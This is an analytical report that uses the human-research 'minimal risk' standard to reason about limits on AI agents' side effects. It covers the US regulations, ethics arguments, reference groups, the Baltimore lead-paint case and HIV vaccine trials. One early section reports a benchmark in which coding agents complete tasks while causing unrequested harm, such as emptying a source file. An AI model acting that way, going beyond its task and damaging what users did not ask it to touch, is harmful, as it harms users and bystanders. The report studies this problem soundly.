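# Setting Limits on AI Side Effects by Comparison with Everyday Risk

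## What minimal risk means and what counts as an AI side effect

Minimal risk is a category in the ethics of research on people. An ethics board (in the United States, an institutional review board, or IRB) normally has to approve a study before it starts. The board may apply lighter rules if the study's risks are no greater than those people ordinarily face in daily life. Above that threshold, researchers have to give the board more justification.

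Developers of AI systems face a similar problem. An AI agent is a program that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as running commands or sending messages, and those actions change more than what its user asked for. Some of the extra changes do harm, so limiting them seems sensible. But a limit of zero would stop the agent from doing anything, because even renaming a file writes to a disk, uses electricity and adds a line to a log. People therefore have to decide how much disturbance to allow.

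Regulators of research faced the same difficulty with risk. A National Academies committee pointed out in *Defining, Interpreting, and Applying Concepts of Risk and Benefit in Clinical Research* that researchers can rarely be sure a study is entirely free of risk. A "no risk" rule for studies that offer their participants no benefit would therefore block much research that improves children's health. Regulators instead allowed a small amount of risk and set the limit by comparison with the risks of ordinary life.

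### The legal definition

The US defines minimal risk in title 45, section 46.102 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021). A study carries minimal risk when the anticipated "probability and magnitude of harm or discomfort" are "not greater in and of themselves" than those people ordinarily encounter in daily life or during "routine physical or psychological examinations or tests".

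Probability is how likely a harm is, and magnitude is how bad it would be. A blood draw almost certainly stings and very rarely causes serious injury, and a board has to consider both. In *Determining Minimal Risk in Social and Behavioral Research* (2014), the National Research Council warned that many boards tend to focus on how bad an outcome would be and neglect how unlikely it is, so they judge the risk to all participants by the most fragile one they can imagine. The definition gives no formula for combining the two, so it leaves open whether a one-in-a-million chance of death is a greater risk than a near-certain headache.

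"Discomfort" widens the test beyond injury. The National Academies read it as covering passing but unpleasant experiences, such as nausea, embarrassment and fear.

The text then gives two standards of comparison, daily life and routine examinations, joined by "or". Daily life is the looser standard because it includes a wide range of risks, even for people who never go skydiving. The National Academies cite the complaint of Loretta Kopelman, a philosopher of medicine, that the phrase may explain something obscure by something even more obscure. Routine examinations are easier to define, since a board can list what happens at a check-up.

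The definition of minimal risk does not include benefits, so two studies that put people through identical procedures carry the same level of risk, even if one may cure a disease and the other will settle a trivial point. Review boards weigh benefits under a different provision.

### Where the wording came from

The idea of minimal risk goes back to the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects, which Congress created in 1974 to draw up ethical guidelines for research on people. Its report *Research Involving Children* (1977) defined minimal risk as harm no more likely and no more serious than "healthy children" normally encounter in daily life or in routine medical or psychological check-ups. Its examples were routine immunization, blood and urine samples, modest changes in diet, most questionnaires, and puzzles. Research exceeds minimal risk if its questions cause enough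 anxiety, or if its results will reach people or institutions that may use them against the child. The commission therefore considered social and psychological harms as well as physical ones from the start.

The phrase about healthy children disappeared within the next six years. In 1978, when the Commission turned to research in general, it wrote "normal persons". The Department of Health, Education, and Welfare changed this to "healthy individuals" in its proposed rule, HEW (1979). Eleven comments addressed the definition, and some of their writers objected to the comparison with healthy people and wanted one specific to the population under study. The department, by then renamed Health and Human Services, accepted the objection. In the preamble to the final rule, HHS (1981) explained that it meant the risks in the daily lives "of the subjects of the research", but the rule itself named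 no group.

Two years later, HHS's *Additional Protections for Children Involved as Subjects In Research* (1983) set separate rules for children, adopting the Commission's recommendations "with some changes". These rules rely on the general definition, so they also leave out the healthy child, for whom the Commission had first devised the standard.

When the definition named healthy children, the threshold for minimal risk was the same for every study. Without that reference, a review board can set a higher threshold for participants whose own lives are more dangerous, so a procedure too risky for a healthy child can count as minimal risk for a child who is ill or lives somewhere violent. The National Research Council blamed the omission for continuing confusion and wide variation in boards' decisions.

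Institutions have filled the gap themselves. The University of Washington's policy page on *minimal risk* uses the general population as its reference point. UCSF's *Tip Sheet* prints the federal definition with the words "of the general population" added. The federal definition for research on prisoners has kept its reference to a healthy person.

### What the finding decides

A finding of minimal risk makes approval quicker. Ordinarily, a study needs the votes of a majority of the members present at a board meeting. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, if the study falls into a category on a published list, the chair or an experienced member can approve it without a meeting, unless that reviewer judges that it exceeds minimal risk. Only the full board can reject a study. Studies eligible for this route also normally don't need the review that other research undergoes at least once a year.

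HEW's 1979 draft list shows what officials meant by minimal risk. It included hair and nail clippings, voice recordings, moderate exercise by healthy volunteers, and blood draws of up to 450 millilitres in six weeks from adults who were not anaemic, pregnant or significantly weakened. The department's advisory committee, SACHRP, has since proposed a revised list. Under its *Recommendations on the Expedited Review List*, a board would presume that a listed study is minimal risk. The current rules already favour that presumption, because a reviewer who thinks a listed study is more than minimal risk must write down why.

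The finding also bears on consent. A board may let researchers proceed without informed consent, but minimal risk is only one of the conditions:

- the study involves no more than minimal risk;
- researchers could not practicably carry it out without the waiver;
- if they use information that identifies people, they could not practicably do the work with anonymous data;
- the waiver will not adversely affect the participants' rights and welfare;
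- where appropriate, participants receive further information afterwards.

Until recently, this exception was narrower for drug and device studies. The FDA's *Institutional Review Board Waiver or Alteration of Informed Consent for Minimal Risk* (2023) extended it to the clinical investigations the agency regulates.

The minimal-risk threshold restricts research most when participants cannot consent, and there it comes close to being a real limit. *Overcoming burdens in the regulation of clinical research in children* (Levine, Genel and colleagues, 2011) lists minimal-risk research as the first category of studies of children. Even these studies require provision for the parents' permission and the child's assent. If a study would expose healthy children to more than minimal risk and would not benefit them, a board cannot approve it alone and has to refer it to the federal government.

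Consenting adults can take part in research that exceeds minimal risk. The general test for approval, in section 46.111 of the Code of Federal Regulations, sets no absolute cap on risk. It requires that risks be reasonable in relation to the expected benefits to participants and the importance of the knowledge expected to result. An adult can therefore volunteer for a trial of a toxic cancer drug. If a review board classifies the trial as above minimal risk, the trial can still be approved, but it needs a slower review by the full board, and participants must receive an explanation of any treatment or compensation available for injuries.

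If AI developers borrowed the minimal risk standard faithfully, it would be closer to a rule for deciding which actions need review than a ban on causing more than everyday disturbance. An AI system could act without asking when the risk was below the threshold, but someone would have to review any action above it first. However, the people affected by an AI system's side effects have often agreed to nothing. In that respect, they are more like participants under a consent waiver than like the volunteer in the cancer trial.

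### What an AI side effect is

A side effect of an AI system is a change that the system causes and that is not part of its task. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) give an ordinary example in *VERIHARM-BENCH*. A user asks a coding agent for a script that appends one file to another and renumbers all the lines. The script has to work when run repeatedly, without merging the same content twice. The agent's script does the merge correctly but then empties the source file, so that a second run finds nothing left to add. The user never asked the agent to modify that file.

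Chen and colleagues call this "harmful success" and built 150 tasks to measure it. Each task has one automatic test for whether the agent did the job and another for whether a particular harm occurred. On average, four agents, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 95% of the tasks, 58% while causing the harm and only 37% without causing it.

Those rates don't measure how often agents do harm in ordinary work, because the tasks were chosen to produce it. The researchers had one model reword an ordinary scripting job, up to five times, until an agent both succeeded at it and did harm. From 1,046 such cases they kept the 150 that model judges scored highest. Human annotators checked a sample of 25 and accepted 84% as realistic requests with a correctly tested, unintended harm, which leaves some doubt about the rest. However, each task tests for only one harm, so the rates leave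 out any other damage in the same run. The findings still show that completing a task correctly is poor evidence that nothing else has changed. The four agents had no part in building the benchmark and were stronger than the models that did, so the failures were not limited to weak systems.

Side effects need not be harmful. Writing a log entry and using electricity are side effects too, and nobody minds them. A ban on all side effects would therefore be useless, so some graded measure looks attractive.

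Such a measure, usually called an impact measure, is a formula that scores how far an agent's actions move the world from the course it would otherwise have taken. Designers can penalise impact by subtracting the score from the credit the agent gets for the task, or they can cap impact by ruling out any plan that scores above a fixed number. In the file example, a gentler plan was to have the script check whether the lines were already there. If the measure counts the loss of a file's contents, a penalty makes that plan the better one. However, enough credit for the task can outweigh the penalty for a large disturbance. A cap applies however much credit the task offers, but if it is set too low, the agent can't do the task at all.

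### What changed, and how much change is acceptable

Two questions about such a score are easy to confuse. One is what the system changed, which can only be answered against a baseline, a course of events to compare with what happened. Suppose a clean-up program was due to delete the source file at midnight anyway. The agent looks responsible for the file's contents being gone by morning if the baseline is the files as they stood when it began, but if the baseline is what would have happened had it done nothing, it only caused the loss a few hours early.

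The other question is how much change is acceptable, which requires a threshold that no baseline supplies. Comparison with a baseline can show that the agent wiped a file, but whether the loss is acceptable depends on whether the file held scratch notes or a year's accounts, and on what people will tolerate.

Everyday risk invites the confusion because it sounds like a baseline. It is, after all, the risk people face anyway. A little arithmetic shows why it cannot do both jobs. Let *d* be the risk a person runs in ordinary life and *s* the risk that a study adds on top. If ordinary life were a ceiling on the person's total risk, the rule would be *d* + *s* ≤ *d*. Then *s* would have to be zero, which is the "no risk" rule that would have blocked so much research. The legal definition compares the added risk alone with ordinary risk: *s* ≤ *d*. Under that rule a participant's total risk can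 as much as double. (This treats *d* as one number, and the regulation leaves open whether that number should stand for a whole day or a single activity.)

The Code of Federal Regulations defines the baseline and the threshold for risk in separate sections. Section 46.111 sets the baseline by requiring review boards to count only the risks and benefits that result from the research, excluding those of treatments the participants would receive anyway. The threshold for minimal risk, in section 46.102, is the level of risk ordinarily encountered in daily life or routine check-ups.

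For an AI agent, a natural baseline is "the system does nothing". Using that as the threshold too would forbid every change, so the agent could do nothing. A minimal-risk limit for AI would set only the threshold, and the baseline would be chosen separately.

The research rules cover people who take part in studies, so they don't provide a ready-made limit on AI side effects. Each test in Chen and colleagues' benchmark gives a yes-or-no result for one chosen harm, with no scale for comparing an emptied file with the losses of an ordinary week. This report connects the two by analogy, and each step of the analogy needs its own defence. For example, people overwrite their own files by mistake on ordinary days, but whether that makes it acceptable for an agent to do the same depends on why everyday risk should justify anything.

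## Why everyday risk might justify a limit

Almost everything people do puts somebody else at a small risk of serious harm. A person driving to work might hit a pedestrian, and drivers do not ask pedestrians for consent. If imposing risk without consent were always wrong, nearly every action would be wrong. The philosophers Hayenhjelm and Wolff call this the "problem of paralysis", as the bioethicist Binik explains in *Does benefit justify research with children?* (2017). But simply adding up harms and benefits is too permissive, because it can allow grave risks to a few people whenever enough others each gain a little.

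A workable rule therefore has to permit some risk without consent but also limit it, and everyday risk offers a limit. But that people already run a risk does not by itself justify letting a researcher, or the operator of an AI system, impose an additional risk of the same size. Writers on research ethics have offered three reasons for allowing it, mostly in the case of studies of children, who cannot consent, and procedures that do not benefit the child, such as taking an extra blood sample for science. Paul Ramsey, an early and prominent critic, thought that nothing could justify such procedures and told researchers who went ahead to "sin bravely".

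### Replacing one risk with another

Freedman, Fuks and Weijer (1993), in *In Loco Parentis*, argued that the risks of research partly replace other risks. A child who spends an hour giving blood at a clinic does not spend that hour in a playground. If the clinic is no more dangerous than the playground, the study leaves the child no worse off.

Suppose a person's ordinary risk is *d*, and a study replaces part of it, *r*, with its own risk, *s*. The person's total risk is then *d* − *r* + *s*, which is no higher than *d* as long as *s* ≤ *r*. This argument requires very little moral theory, because it doesn't have to show that any extra risk is acceptable.

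However, research risks can continue after the session ends. *A Defense of The-Risks-of-Daily-Life* (Binik, 2017) gives the example of a child who takes an experimental drug, leaves the clinic and goes cycling while the drug is still active. The child then faces the risks of the drug and of cycling together. This example limits Freedman and colleagues' argument but doesn't refute it, because they claimed only that research risks replace others "to a degree".

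People may also postpone the displaced activity rather than skip it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Clinical Research*, a participant who drives to the clinic may put off a trip to the mall until afterwards. The participant then makes two car trips instead of one, which may double the risk of a serious crash. Over the whole week, *r* is close to zero.

Even when taking part in a study does replace another activity, *r* varies from person to person. A child who would have spent the afternoon reading gives up almost no risk, far less than one who would have been climbing trees. According to the encyclopedia, a strict application of the argument would require researchers to work out what each participant would otherwise be doing and enrol only those who would have run at least as much risk as the study poses. The argument therefore supports a limit based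 on the risk a particular person gives up, which may differ greatly from the risk of an ordinary day. It works best for short, self-contained procedures with no after-effects.

### Accepting a risk and ignoring it

As a second reason, Freedman and colleagues argued that society judges everyday risk acceptable and doesn't merely put up with it. If so, a researcher who stays within that level relies on a judgement the community has already made.

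Some of what happens to children every day is not acceptable to anyone. Many children face bullying or abuse because adults have failed to stop it. Binik therefore counts only the daily lives of children who fare well.

The bioethicist David Wendler made a more damaging reply in 2010, arguing that people are calm about everyday risks because they mostly ignore or misjudge them, and that this calm does not justify imposing the same risks on children. Plenty of evidence shows that people misjudge risks, and Binik reviews much of it. People estimate how common heart attacks are by recalling cases among people they know. They overestimate rare causes of death, underestimate common ones and expect bad things to happen to others rather than themselves. Their attitude to a risk also depends on how familiar it is and how much control they feel they have, neither of which is a good guide to its size.

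Some of this neglect is sensible, since nobody could get through the day while thinking about every way that crossing a road might go wrong. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that sensible neglect doesn't justify imposing risks on others either. If I ignore a risk because worrying about it would do me more harm than good, that has no bearing on what someone else may do to me for a third person's benefit.

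Experts, too, can treat minimal risk as if it ruled out serious harm. Ramsey reported that members of the National Commission, which wrote the original definition of minimal risk, often used "minimal" and "negligible" as if they meant the same thing. They then wanted guaranteed compensation for anyone seriously injured by such research.

The same evidence does support a more modest use of everyday risk. Wendler (2006), in *Three Steps to Protecting Pediatric Research Participants from Excessive Risks*, pointed out that reviewers who rely on their own perceptions make systematic errors, and that comparison with daily life gives them an external check. This is a good reason to give an ethics board some fixed comparison, but it doesn't show that the risks of daily life are the right level.

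### Trading safety for a worthwhile life

Binik accepts that people are bad at estimating risk but draws a different conclusion. Parents decide whether to take a child to the grocery store by asking whether they need groceries and whether the trip is a good use of time, not by looking up accident statistics. Binik doubts that most families would change their behaviour even if they learned they had badly underestimated the danger. On this view, people fit their sense of risk to the activities they value rather than trying to keep every risk as low as possible.

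A community that accepts everyday risks is then giving up some safety so that its members can live the kinds of lives they want. Binik argues that this tradeoff is reasonable, at least in societies where children flourish. Medical research is another valuable project in which some people bear risks for others, so the level of risk that is reasonable in daily life should be reasonable there too.

Binik offers no data for the prediction about families. Even if it is true, it may not be enough to support Binik's argument, because a family with no other way to buy food will keep driving whatever it thinks of the danger.

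Some survey evidence suggests that people judge a risk partly by its purpose. Researchers showed 1,658 US adults one of four hypothetical studies that differed in risk and social value, according to Relias Media's *IRBs Determine Acceptable Risk for Pediatric Studies*. About 85% said it can be appropriate to expose children to risk for the benefit of others, and 61% accepted somewhat higher risks for a greater benefit, such as a possible cure for cancer. Respondents were less willing to enrol their own children. These answers fit Binik's account of why people accept risk, but they are harder to reconcile with a fixed threshold, since someone who accepts more risk for a cancer cure isn't applying the same limit to every study.

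Binik's threshold for everyday risk is a range of risks that a child might meet on any given day, including those of occasional events such as a peaceful rally, rather than a single number. If recycling carried a one-in-a-thousand chance of a cut, a parent couldn't decide from that figure alone whether a child should recycle, although people might give up an activity if the figure were bad enough. The threshold also assumes the usual precautions, so the relevant comparison is a car journey with a seat belt.

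One objection is that people accept everyday risks because they get something in return. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of riding a school bus, whose risks seem worth taking because the child gets an education. A procedure that does the child no good lacks this justification, so the risk of the bus ride can't be used to decide how much risk is acceptable in the procedure.

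Binik has two answers. One is that only some everyday activities benefit the child. Learning to ski does, but riding along on a parent's work errand does not, and parents accept both. The threshold should therefore refer to everyday experiences that would be acceptable even without a benefit to the child. This meets the objection, but it excludes skiing and riding the school bus and leaves far fewer activities for comparison. It is also hard to be sure that the remaining activities don't benefit the child at all, since even riding along on the errand saves the child from being left at home alone.

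The second answer is that communities, like individuals, accept risks in exchange for benefits. They encourage household recycling and clean-up days, which carry some risk of cuts and strains, because a cleaner environment will largely benefit future people. This is closer to research, where participants bear risks to help future patients. Most of Binik's examples involve only minor injuries. Binik does count the chance of dying on the drive to the clean-up day, but a critic could reply that families accept that risk because driving is so generally useful to them. This answer is still the stronger of the two, and it makes the whole argument depend on the value of the project that imposes the risk.

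### Other activities to compare with

The limit could be based on a comparison other than daily life, and Binik sets three tests for any alternative. *Generality* means that it must work for children of every age, including babies. *Fidelity* means that it must fit common moral beliefs about how to treat children. *Defensibility* means that there must be good reasons for setting the limit at that level rather than another.

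Loretta Kopelman and the philosopher David Resnik favour the routine medical examination of a healthy child as the standard. It is easy to apply but not defensible, because doctors carry out check-ups to benefit the child. Różyńska (2025), in *How best to interpret the minimal risk threshold in the EU Regulation*, calls this mismatch an "ethical disanalogy". The expected benefit to a patient justifies the risks of treatment, but when a study offers the participant no benefit, only its social and scientific value can justify its risks. Różyńska regards this as the strongest argument against comparing research with either treatment or routine examinations.

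The standard is also very strict. Wendler noted that the only invasive test in the American guidelines for healthy children was a single heel prick at birth. A limit at that level would rule out nearly all research with any *net risk*, or risk that outweighs the expected benefit to the participant. If doctors stopped drawing blood from healthy children, the standard could also forbid blood draws in research, even though they were no more dangerous than before.

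Wendler's own proposal was to compare research with charitable activities, such as planting crops, visiting the sick or collecting donations door to door. Children do these things for strangers, as they do in research, so the comparison avoids the problem of personal benefit. Its main defect is that it doesn't apply to children of every age. Habitat for Humanity, a charity that builds homes, keeps children under 16 off its construction sites and gives no tasks at all to those under five. Babies do no charity work, so this standard gives no basis for including them in research, and doctors would have to keep treating them with medicines never tested on babies. Binik also finds the standard too narrow because it leaves out valuable activities that aren't charity, such as promoting public health.

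Terrence Ackerman argued that research could impose on children the level of risk that is appropriate for moral education at home. Parents may expose children to small risks as part of that education, for instance by making them wash the dishes and risk a cut. They may also ask a child to wait for hours in an emergency room while a doctor sets a sibling's broken bone.

But parents disagree about what is appropriate. James Mill had his son, the philosopher John Stuart Mill, learning Greek at three and Latin at eight. The son became one of the most influential thinkers of his century and blamed this training for a severe depression at twenty. It is hard to say whether that upbringing was appropriate. Ackerman could use the law as the limit instead, but then researchers could do anything to a child short of abuse or neglect. The proposal has the same difficulty with babies, who are too young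 for moral education.

Binik argues that daily life passes all three tests. Babies have daily lives too, with bumps in the stroller and loud noises, and most people already think the ordinary activities of thriving children are permissible. For the third test, defensibility, Binik uses the replacement argument when a study replaces other risks and the trade-off argument when it doesn't. Daily life does better than the alternatives on the first two tests, but its success on the third depends on Binik's answers about benefit.

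Różyńska would define minimal risk without comparing it to everyday risk. A study that offers participants no benefit would be minimal risk if serious or moderate harm is at most very unlikely and researchers have done enough to reduce the chance of slight, temporary harm. A regularly updated list of example procedures would help boards apply the definition. This approach avoids having to explain why the risks of daily life should set the limit, but somebody still has to decide how unlikely "very unlikely" is and which procedures belong on the list. Różyńska wants to leave boards room for judgement but also worries that they make arbitrary and inconsistent decisions without guidance, so they would depend heavily on the list.

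### What carries over to an AI system

None of these writers was discussing AI agents, but their arguments can be applied to one. The replacement argument applies when an agent takes over a job that a person would have done anyway. An office worker who clears out old files by hand will sometimes delete the wrong one. If an agent does the clearing instead, *r* is the risk from the worker's mistakes, and the agent adds nothing to the total risk as long as its own risk is no higher than *r*. This rule is useful, but it compares the agent with the worker and doesn't need to refer to the risks of daily life.

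More often, the agent's risks will be additional. Agents are cheap and fast, so people give them jobs that nobody would otherwise have done, in which case *r* is zero. An agent's effects can also outlast its task, like those of the drug in the cycling child. An agent that changes the access settings on a folder may leave it open to strangers for months. Replacement also requires *r* and *s* to fall on the same person. If an agent saves its user from a mistake but emails a stranger's medical records to the wrong address, the reduction in the user's risk does not offset the harm to the stranger.

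The acceptance argument is weaker still. People are mostly not bothered when they overwrite their own files by mistake, but that kind of mistake is familiar and they feel in control when they make it, which are two of the features that make a risk easy to ignore. When an agent wipes the file, the owner has less control and perhaps no warning. People's tolerance of their own mistakes is therefore poor evidence that they would accept the same loss from an agent. Even if they came to ignore such losses, Wendler's reply would apply.

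The remaining argument is the trade-off argument, which must also cover bystanders, because an agent working for one person can harm others who gain nothing from the task. Such cases are common in daily life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the examples of a shopper who adds to the neighbours' pollution by driving to the store and a speeding ambulance that endangers pedestrians for the sake of the patient inside. Hardly anyone thinks driving or ambulances are wrong for that reason. So a task can be acceptable even if a bystander gets nothing from it.

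People tolerate the risks of traffic partly because, over time, most of those who bear them also share the benefits. The pedestrian may need an ambulance one day, and the neighbours drive too. Drivers also need licences and have to obey speed limits. Some commentators use these same cases to argue that research is over-regulated, and a developer might say the same of AI agents, but the argument looks much weaker if the same people always gain and others always bear the risks. An agent that arranges hospital appointments has a reasonable claim to impose some small risks on people outside the hospital, but one that floods strangers' inboxes with advertising has very little, even if each message does no more harm than an ordinary annoyance. Binik's comparison is with a car journey with a seat belt, and an agent could likewise claim an everyday level of risk only if it took ordinary precautions,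 such as backing up a file before editing it.

The trade-off argument therefore applies to AI agents only where their work has social value. Besides setting a risk threshold, most research regulations require review boards to find that a study has important social value and that researchers have minimised its risks. An AI agent may take instructions from anyone with an account, and usually no board checks whether the task is worth doing. A developer who copied only the threshold would leave out the requirement of social value, which is the best justification for the threshold.

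A developer could judge whether a whole type of work, such as maintaining hospital records, is worthwhile and allow an everyday level of risk within it, without judging every request separately. Society treats driving this way. It values having a road system, so it doesn't ask whether each car journey is worthwhile. Binik likewise writes about projects and institutions more than single acts. General-purpose agents would be harder to judge this way, because people may use the same agent for both valuable and worthless tasks.

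The argument also applies only to everyday risks that people take for the sake of something worth having. Some of the dangers people live with bring them no benefit, so those shouldn't count. For example, someone whose personal details have leaked several times faces a higher risk of fraud than most people, but that is no reason to let an agent take more chances with those details.

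## Whose daily life sets the limit

The limit on an AI agent's side effects can be based on the everyday risks of the person affected or on those of an average person. Under the first standard, the agent may take more risks with someone's personal details if they have already leaked, while under the second the leaks make no difference. Ethics boards face the same choice when a study enrols people whose lives are more dangerous than most.

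The reference group is the people whose daily life fixes how much risk counts as minimal. Under the *relative standard*, it is the people in the study, however dangerous their lives. Under the *absolute standard*, it is the same group for every study, usually average healthy people in safe surroundings.

Let *d* be the everyday risk of the people in a study, and *d*₀ that of an average healthy person in safe surroundings. The relative standard allows the study to add a risk *s* if *s* ≤ *d*, and the absolute standard allows it if *s* ≤ *d*₀. The relative standard is stricter than the absolute one for people with unusually safe lives, but it allows ten times as much added risk for people whose everyday risk is ten times *d*₀.

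### What the rules say

The American definition of minimal risk does not specify a group, but most official advisers have chosen the absolute standard. The Institute of Medicine, in *Ethical Conduct of Clinical Research Involving Children* (2004), tied the threshold to the experiences of the "normal, healthy, average child". In 2005 the advisory committee SACHRP added that the children must live in "safe environments". It called this a "Uniform Standard", according to HHS, but did not specifically define a safe environment. The FDA also chose the absolute standard, though only in nonbinding draft guidance, *Ethical Considerations for Clinical Investigations of Medical Products Involving Children* (2022). The paediatricians Robert Nelson and Lainie Ross have also defended a single standard for all children.

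An absolute standard sets the same threshold for everyone, but the same procedure can be riskier for some people than for others. The Institute of Medicine let assessments vary with age, because a procedure that is minimal risk for an eight-year-old may be high risk for an infant. It also pointed out that an injection into a muscle is safe for most children but risky for a child with haemophilia, for whom the injection exceeds the threshold.

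In its 2016 international guidelines, the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences also uses the daily life of an average healthy person as the standard. Różyńska reports that the council warns boards not to accept greater research risks for people merely because they are poor, live near dangerous roads or routinely undergo risky cancer treatment.

South Africa's wording falls somewhere in between. A regulation from the country's Department of Health (2014) refers to the risks of daily life "in a stable society". The National Department of Health's *South African Ethics in Health Research Guidelines* (2024) uses the same phrase for research with minors, as does the May 2026 revision. "Stable" seems to exclude the daily life of a country at war, but a stable society can still have dangerous roads, violent crime or widespread HIV. If the phrase means South Africa in peacetime,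 the threshold is the same for everyone there, but it may be higher than in a safer country.

Under Canada's national policy, *TCPS 2 (2022)*, the risks of a study must be no greater than those participants meet "in those aspects of their everyday life that relate to the research". On this wording, a memory study could not expose a firefighter to a risk of burns just because burns are a hazard of the job. A study of firefighting is different, because the job's dangers then relate to the research. To guard against the results of this relative definition, boards have special obligations to people who live with high daily risk, and taking part must not make those people more vulnerable.

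Under the EU's Clinical Trials Regulation, in force since January 2022, a trial that offers a child no benefit may pose only minimal risk "in comparison with the standard treatment of the minor's condition". Różyńska says this could mean that the trial must be about as risky as the treatment, much less risky, or at most slightly riskier. Official recommendations from 2017 support the first reading. On all three readings, research may be riskier when the standard treatment is riskier, so a child on chemotherapy could face more research risk than a child with eczema. Healthy children have no standard treatment to compare with.

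Binik and Weijer argue that the contrast between a uniform and a relative standard is poorly defined, because neither picks out one consistent group of children. "Healthy children", for example, could mean toddlers in Toronto or teenagers in a farming village. They think the real moral question is whether the limit should be set by the daily lives of healthy children or those of the study's own participants. Binik separately proposes using children who are "not unduly burdened" by their daily lives, meaning those who fare well. On that view, a child with well-controlled asthma might belong to the reference group, while a healthy child with abusive parents would not. This criterion explains better than "healthy" does why some lives are a fair comparison, but a board has to decide what faring well involves.

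### The case against the relative standard

Suppose researchers want to study families in a war zone. Shelling is part of those families' daily life, so under a strictly relative standard almost any procedure would count as minimal risk. The same reasoning would let researchers perform painful tests on a child with cancer because the child's doctors already perform them, or take more chances with a child whose home is unsafe.

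The Institute of Medicine rejected these results. It argued that calling a serious risk "minimal" because someone is used to it misuses the word. The threshold is also supposed to identify risks low enough for children who gain nothing from a study, and hardship elsewhere in a child's life does not make a study's risk low. The committee thought a relative standard would be unjust, because it would put more of the risks of research on children already burdened by illness or poverty. It also expected that poor communities would resent learning that researchers could expose their children to more danger than better-off children.

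The relative standard also creates a practical problem. If a study counts as minimal risk in a violent neighbourhood but not in a quiet one, researchers can get approval more easily by going to the violent one. The standard then affects who takes part in research, as well as how much risk they face.

### The Baltimore lead-paint study

A study in Baltimore in the 1990s shows how much can depend on the reference group. The Kennedy Krieger Institute, which is associated with Johns Hopkins University, wanted to know how well cheaper, partial methods of dealing with lead paint worked in rented homes. The Court of Appeals of Maryland described the study in *Grimes v. Kennedy Krieger Institute, Inc* (2001). Landlords carried out different levels of repair, some with public grants or loans. The institute encouraged them to rent to families with young children, and in at least one case required it.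 Over two years, researchers measured the lead dust in the homes and the lead in the children's blood.

Two families sued, alleging that the institute had found lead hazards in their homes and failed to warn them in time. The lower court dismissed both cases, ruling that the researchers owed the children no legal duty. The Court of Appeals disagreed and sent the cases back. It wrote that the researchers arguably intended the children to be "the canaries in the mines" without clearly telling the parents. It also held that parents have no more right than researchers to needlessly put healthy children in potentially hazardous surroundings for research that offers them no treatment.

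If lead dust was an ordinary hazard of old rented housing in the area, a relative standard could count exposure to it as minimal risk. An absolute standard could not, because a healthy child in a safe home does not breathe or swallow lead dust every day.

But choosing the absolute standard doesn't settle the case. Some legal commentators objected that the court had treated the risks of living with lead paint as risks of the research. The study may have reduced exposure for a family that would otherwise have rented an unrepaired house, and increased it for a family that moved in because the study gave priority to those with young children. A board has to establish the baseline, and so what the study changed, before it compares any risk with a threshold.

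The ruling also left the threshold unclear. Pollak, a legal commentator, notes that there had been no trial of the facts. When asked to reconsider, the court explained that by "any risk" it had meant one "beyond the minimal kind of risk that is inherent in any endeavor". This is close to the federal definition of minimal risk, and like that definition, it does not specify whose endeavours count.

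The ethics board at Johns Hopkins University had raised a different worry, that a comparison group of children in modern housing would give blood and get nothing in return. The board suggested saying these children would learn whether safe housing alone was enough to keep their lead levels acceptable. The court saw this as helping researchers get around the rules. A board that cares about the right children can still reclassify a risk by inventing a benefit, so naming a reference group protects participants only if the board applies it honestly.

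### HIV vaccines and the case for local conditions

Most commentators reject the relative standard for dangers in people's surroundings, but it has a serious defence. Some health problems exist mainly in dangerous places. Researchers can't test whether a vaccine prevents HIV by studying teenagers who are rarely exposed to it, and if the threshold is too low where HIV is common, the teenagers who most need a vaccine may never get one tested on people their age. Defenders of the relative standard have cited a vaccine trial among South African adolescents as an example. To address the worry about exploitation, they add conditions, including that working in that community must be scientifically necessary, so that a researcher could not choose a poor township just because approval was easier there.

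Respect for local people also supports the defence. An outside board that limits research risks to those of daily life in a comfortable suburb may be overruling a community that knows its own situation and wants the research. South Africa's National Department of Health warns against assuming that poor people cannot choose responsibly whether to take part, because the assumption is disrespectful and denies their autonomy. It asks for evidence before anyone decides that a community is too vulnerable to invite.

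In 2011 Nelson replied that a relative interpretation was unnecessary and potentially harmful to children, basing the argument on Phambili, an HIV vaccine trial in South Africa. On 23 October 2007 the organisers permanently stopped vaccinating and enrolling people on the advice of the trial's safety board. VAX reported in *Removing the blindfold* that the board also recommended telling participants whether they had received the vaccine or a placebo, and counselling them that the vaccine might have made them more susceptible to HIV. The vaccine could not cause infection, and it was too early to know whether it had increased susceptibility.

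That possibility is a problem for a relative standard. Suppose a vaccine multiplies a person's chance of catching HIV by *k*. If the everyday chance is *d*, the added risk is (*k* − 1)*d*, and the relative standard permits it whenever (*k* − 1)*d* ≤ *d*. The *d* cancels, so the condition is *k* ≤ 2, and a vaccine that doubled people's chance of infection would count as minimal risk everywhere. Doubling adds one infection per thousand people where *d* is one in a thousand and fifty where it is fifty in a thousand, so the relative standard allows the most extra infections where infection is already most common. These numbers are invented, and no ethics board would knowingly approve such a vaccine.

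There is also a good argument that the relative standard is unnecessary, because studies can go ahead even when they exceed minimal risk. South Africa's own guidelines let minors join such studies if the research may benefit them directly. They also allow a minor increase over minimal risk without direct benefit, if the study is very likely to produce significant knowledge. Both routes require researchers to justify the extra risk openly, whereas a relative standard hides that risk by defining it as minimal.

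The defenders are still right that local conditions matter. Local people should have a say in whether a study is worth doing, and researchers need to know local conditions to estimate how much harm a procedure would do there. Neither point requires a higher threshold for people in danger.

### Choosing a reference group for an AI system

Nobody enrols to be exposed to an AI agent's side effects, so there is no exact counterpart to a study's participants. The closest counterparts are the user who gives the agent its task and the people its actions affect. A developer could instead base the limit on the daily life of an average person in safe conditions, or of a competent human doing the same job.

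The user's own life is a reasonable standard in some ways, because the user chose the agent and can often check its work. Canada's wording would narrow the comparison to the relevant part of everyday life, so an agent that tidies folders would be judged against the user's risk of losing files, not their risk of a car crash. But this standard would let an agent be less careful for careless users. Someone who never makes backups loses files often, so the agent would be allowed to lose more files on a computer where they can't be recovered. The user's habits also don't justify risks to anyone else, so an agent shouldn't gamble with a client's savings just because the user gambles with their own.

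Setting the limit by the daily lives of the people affected repeats the problem of the dangerous neighbourhood. An agent that processes welfare claims would be allowed the most mistakes with people whose claims officials already mishandle most often. Those people's circumstances should instead count in the way haemophilia does, by making the same error a greater risk. A payment that arrives a week late does more harm to someone with no savings, so it should reach the limit sooner.

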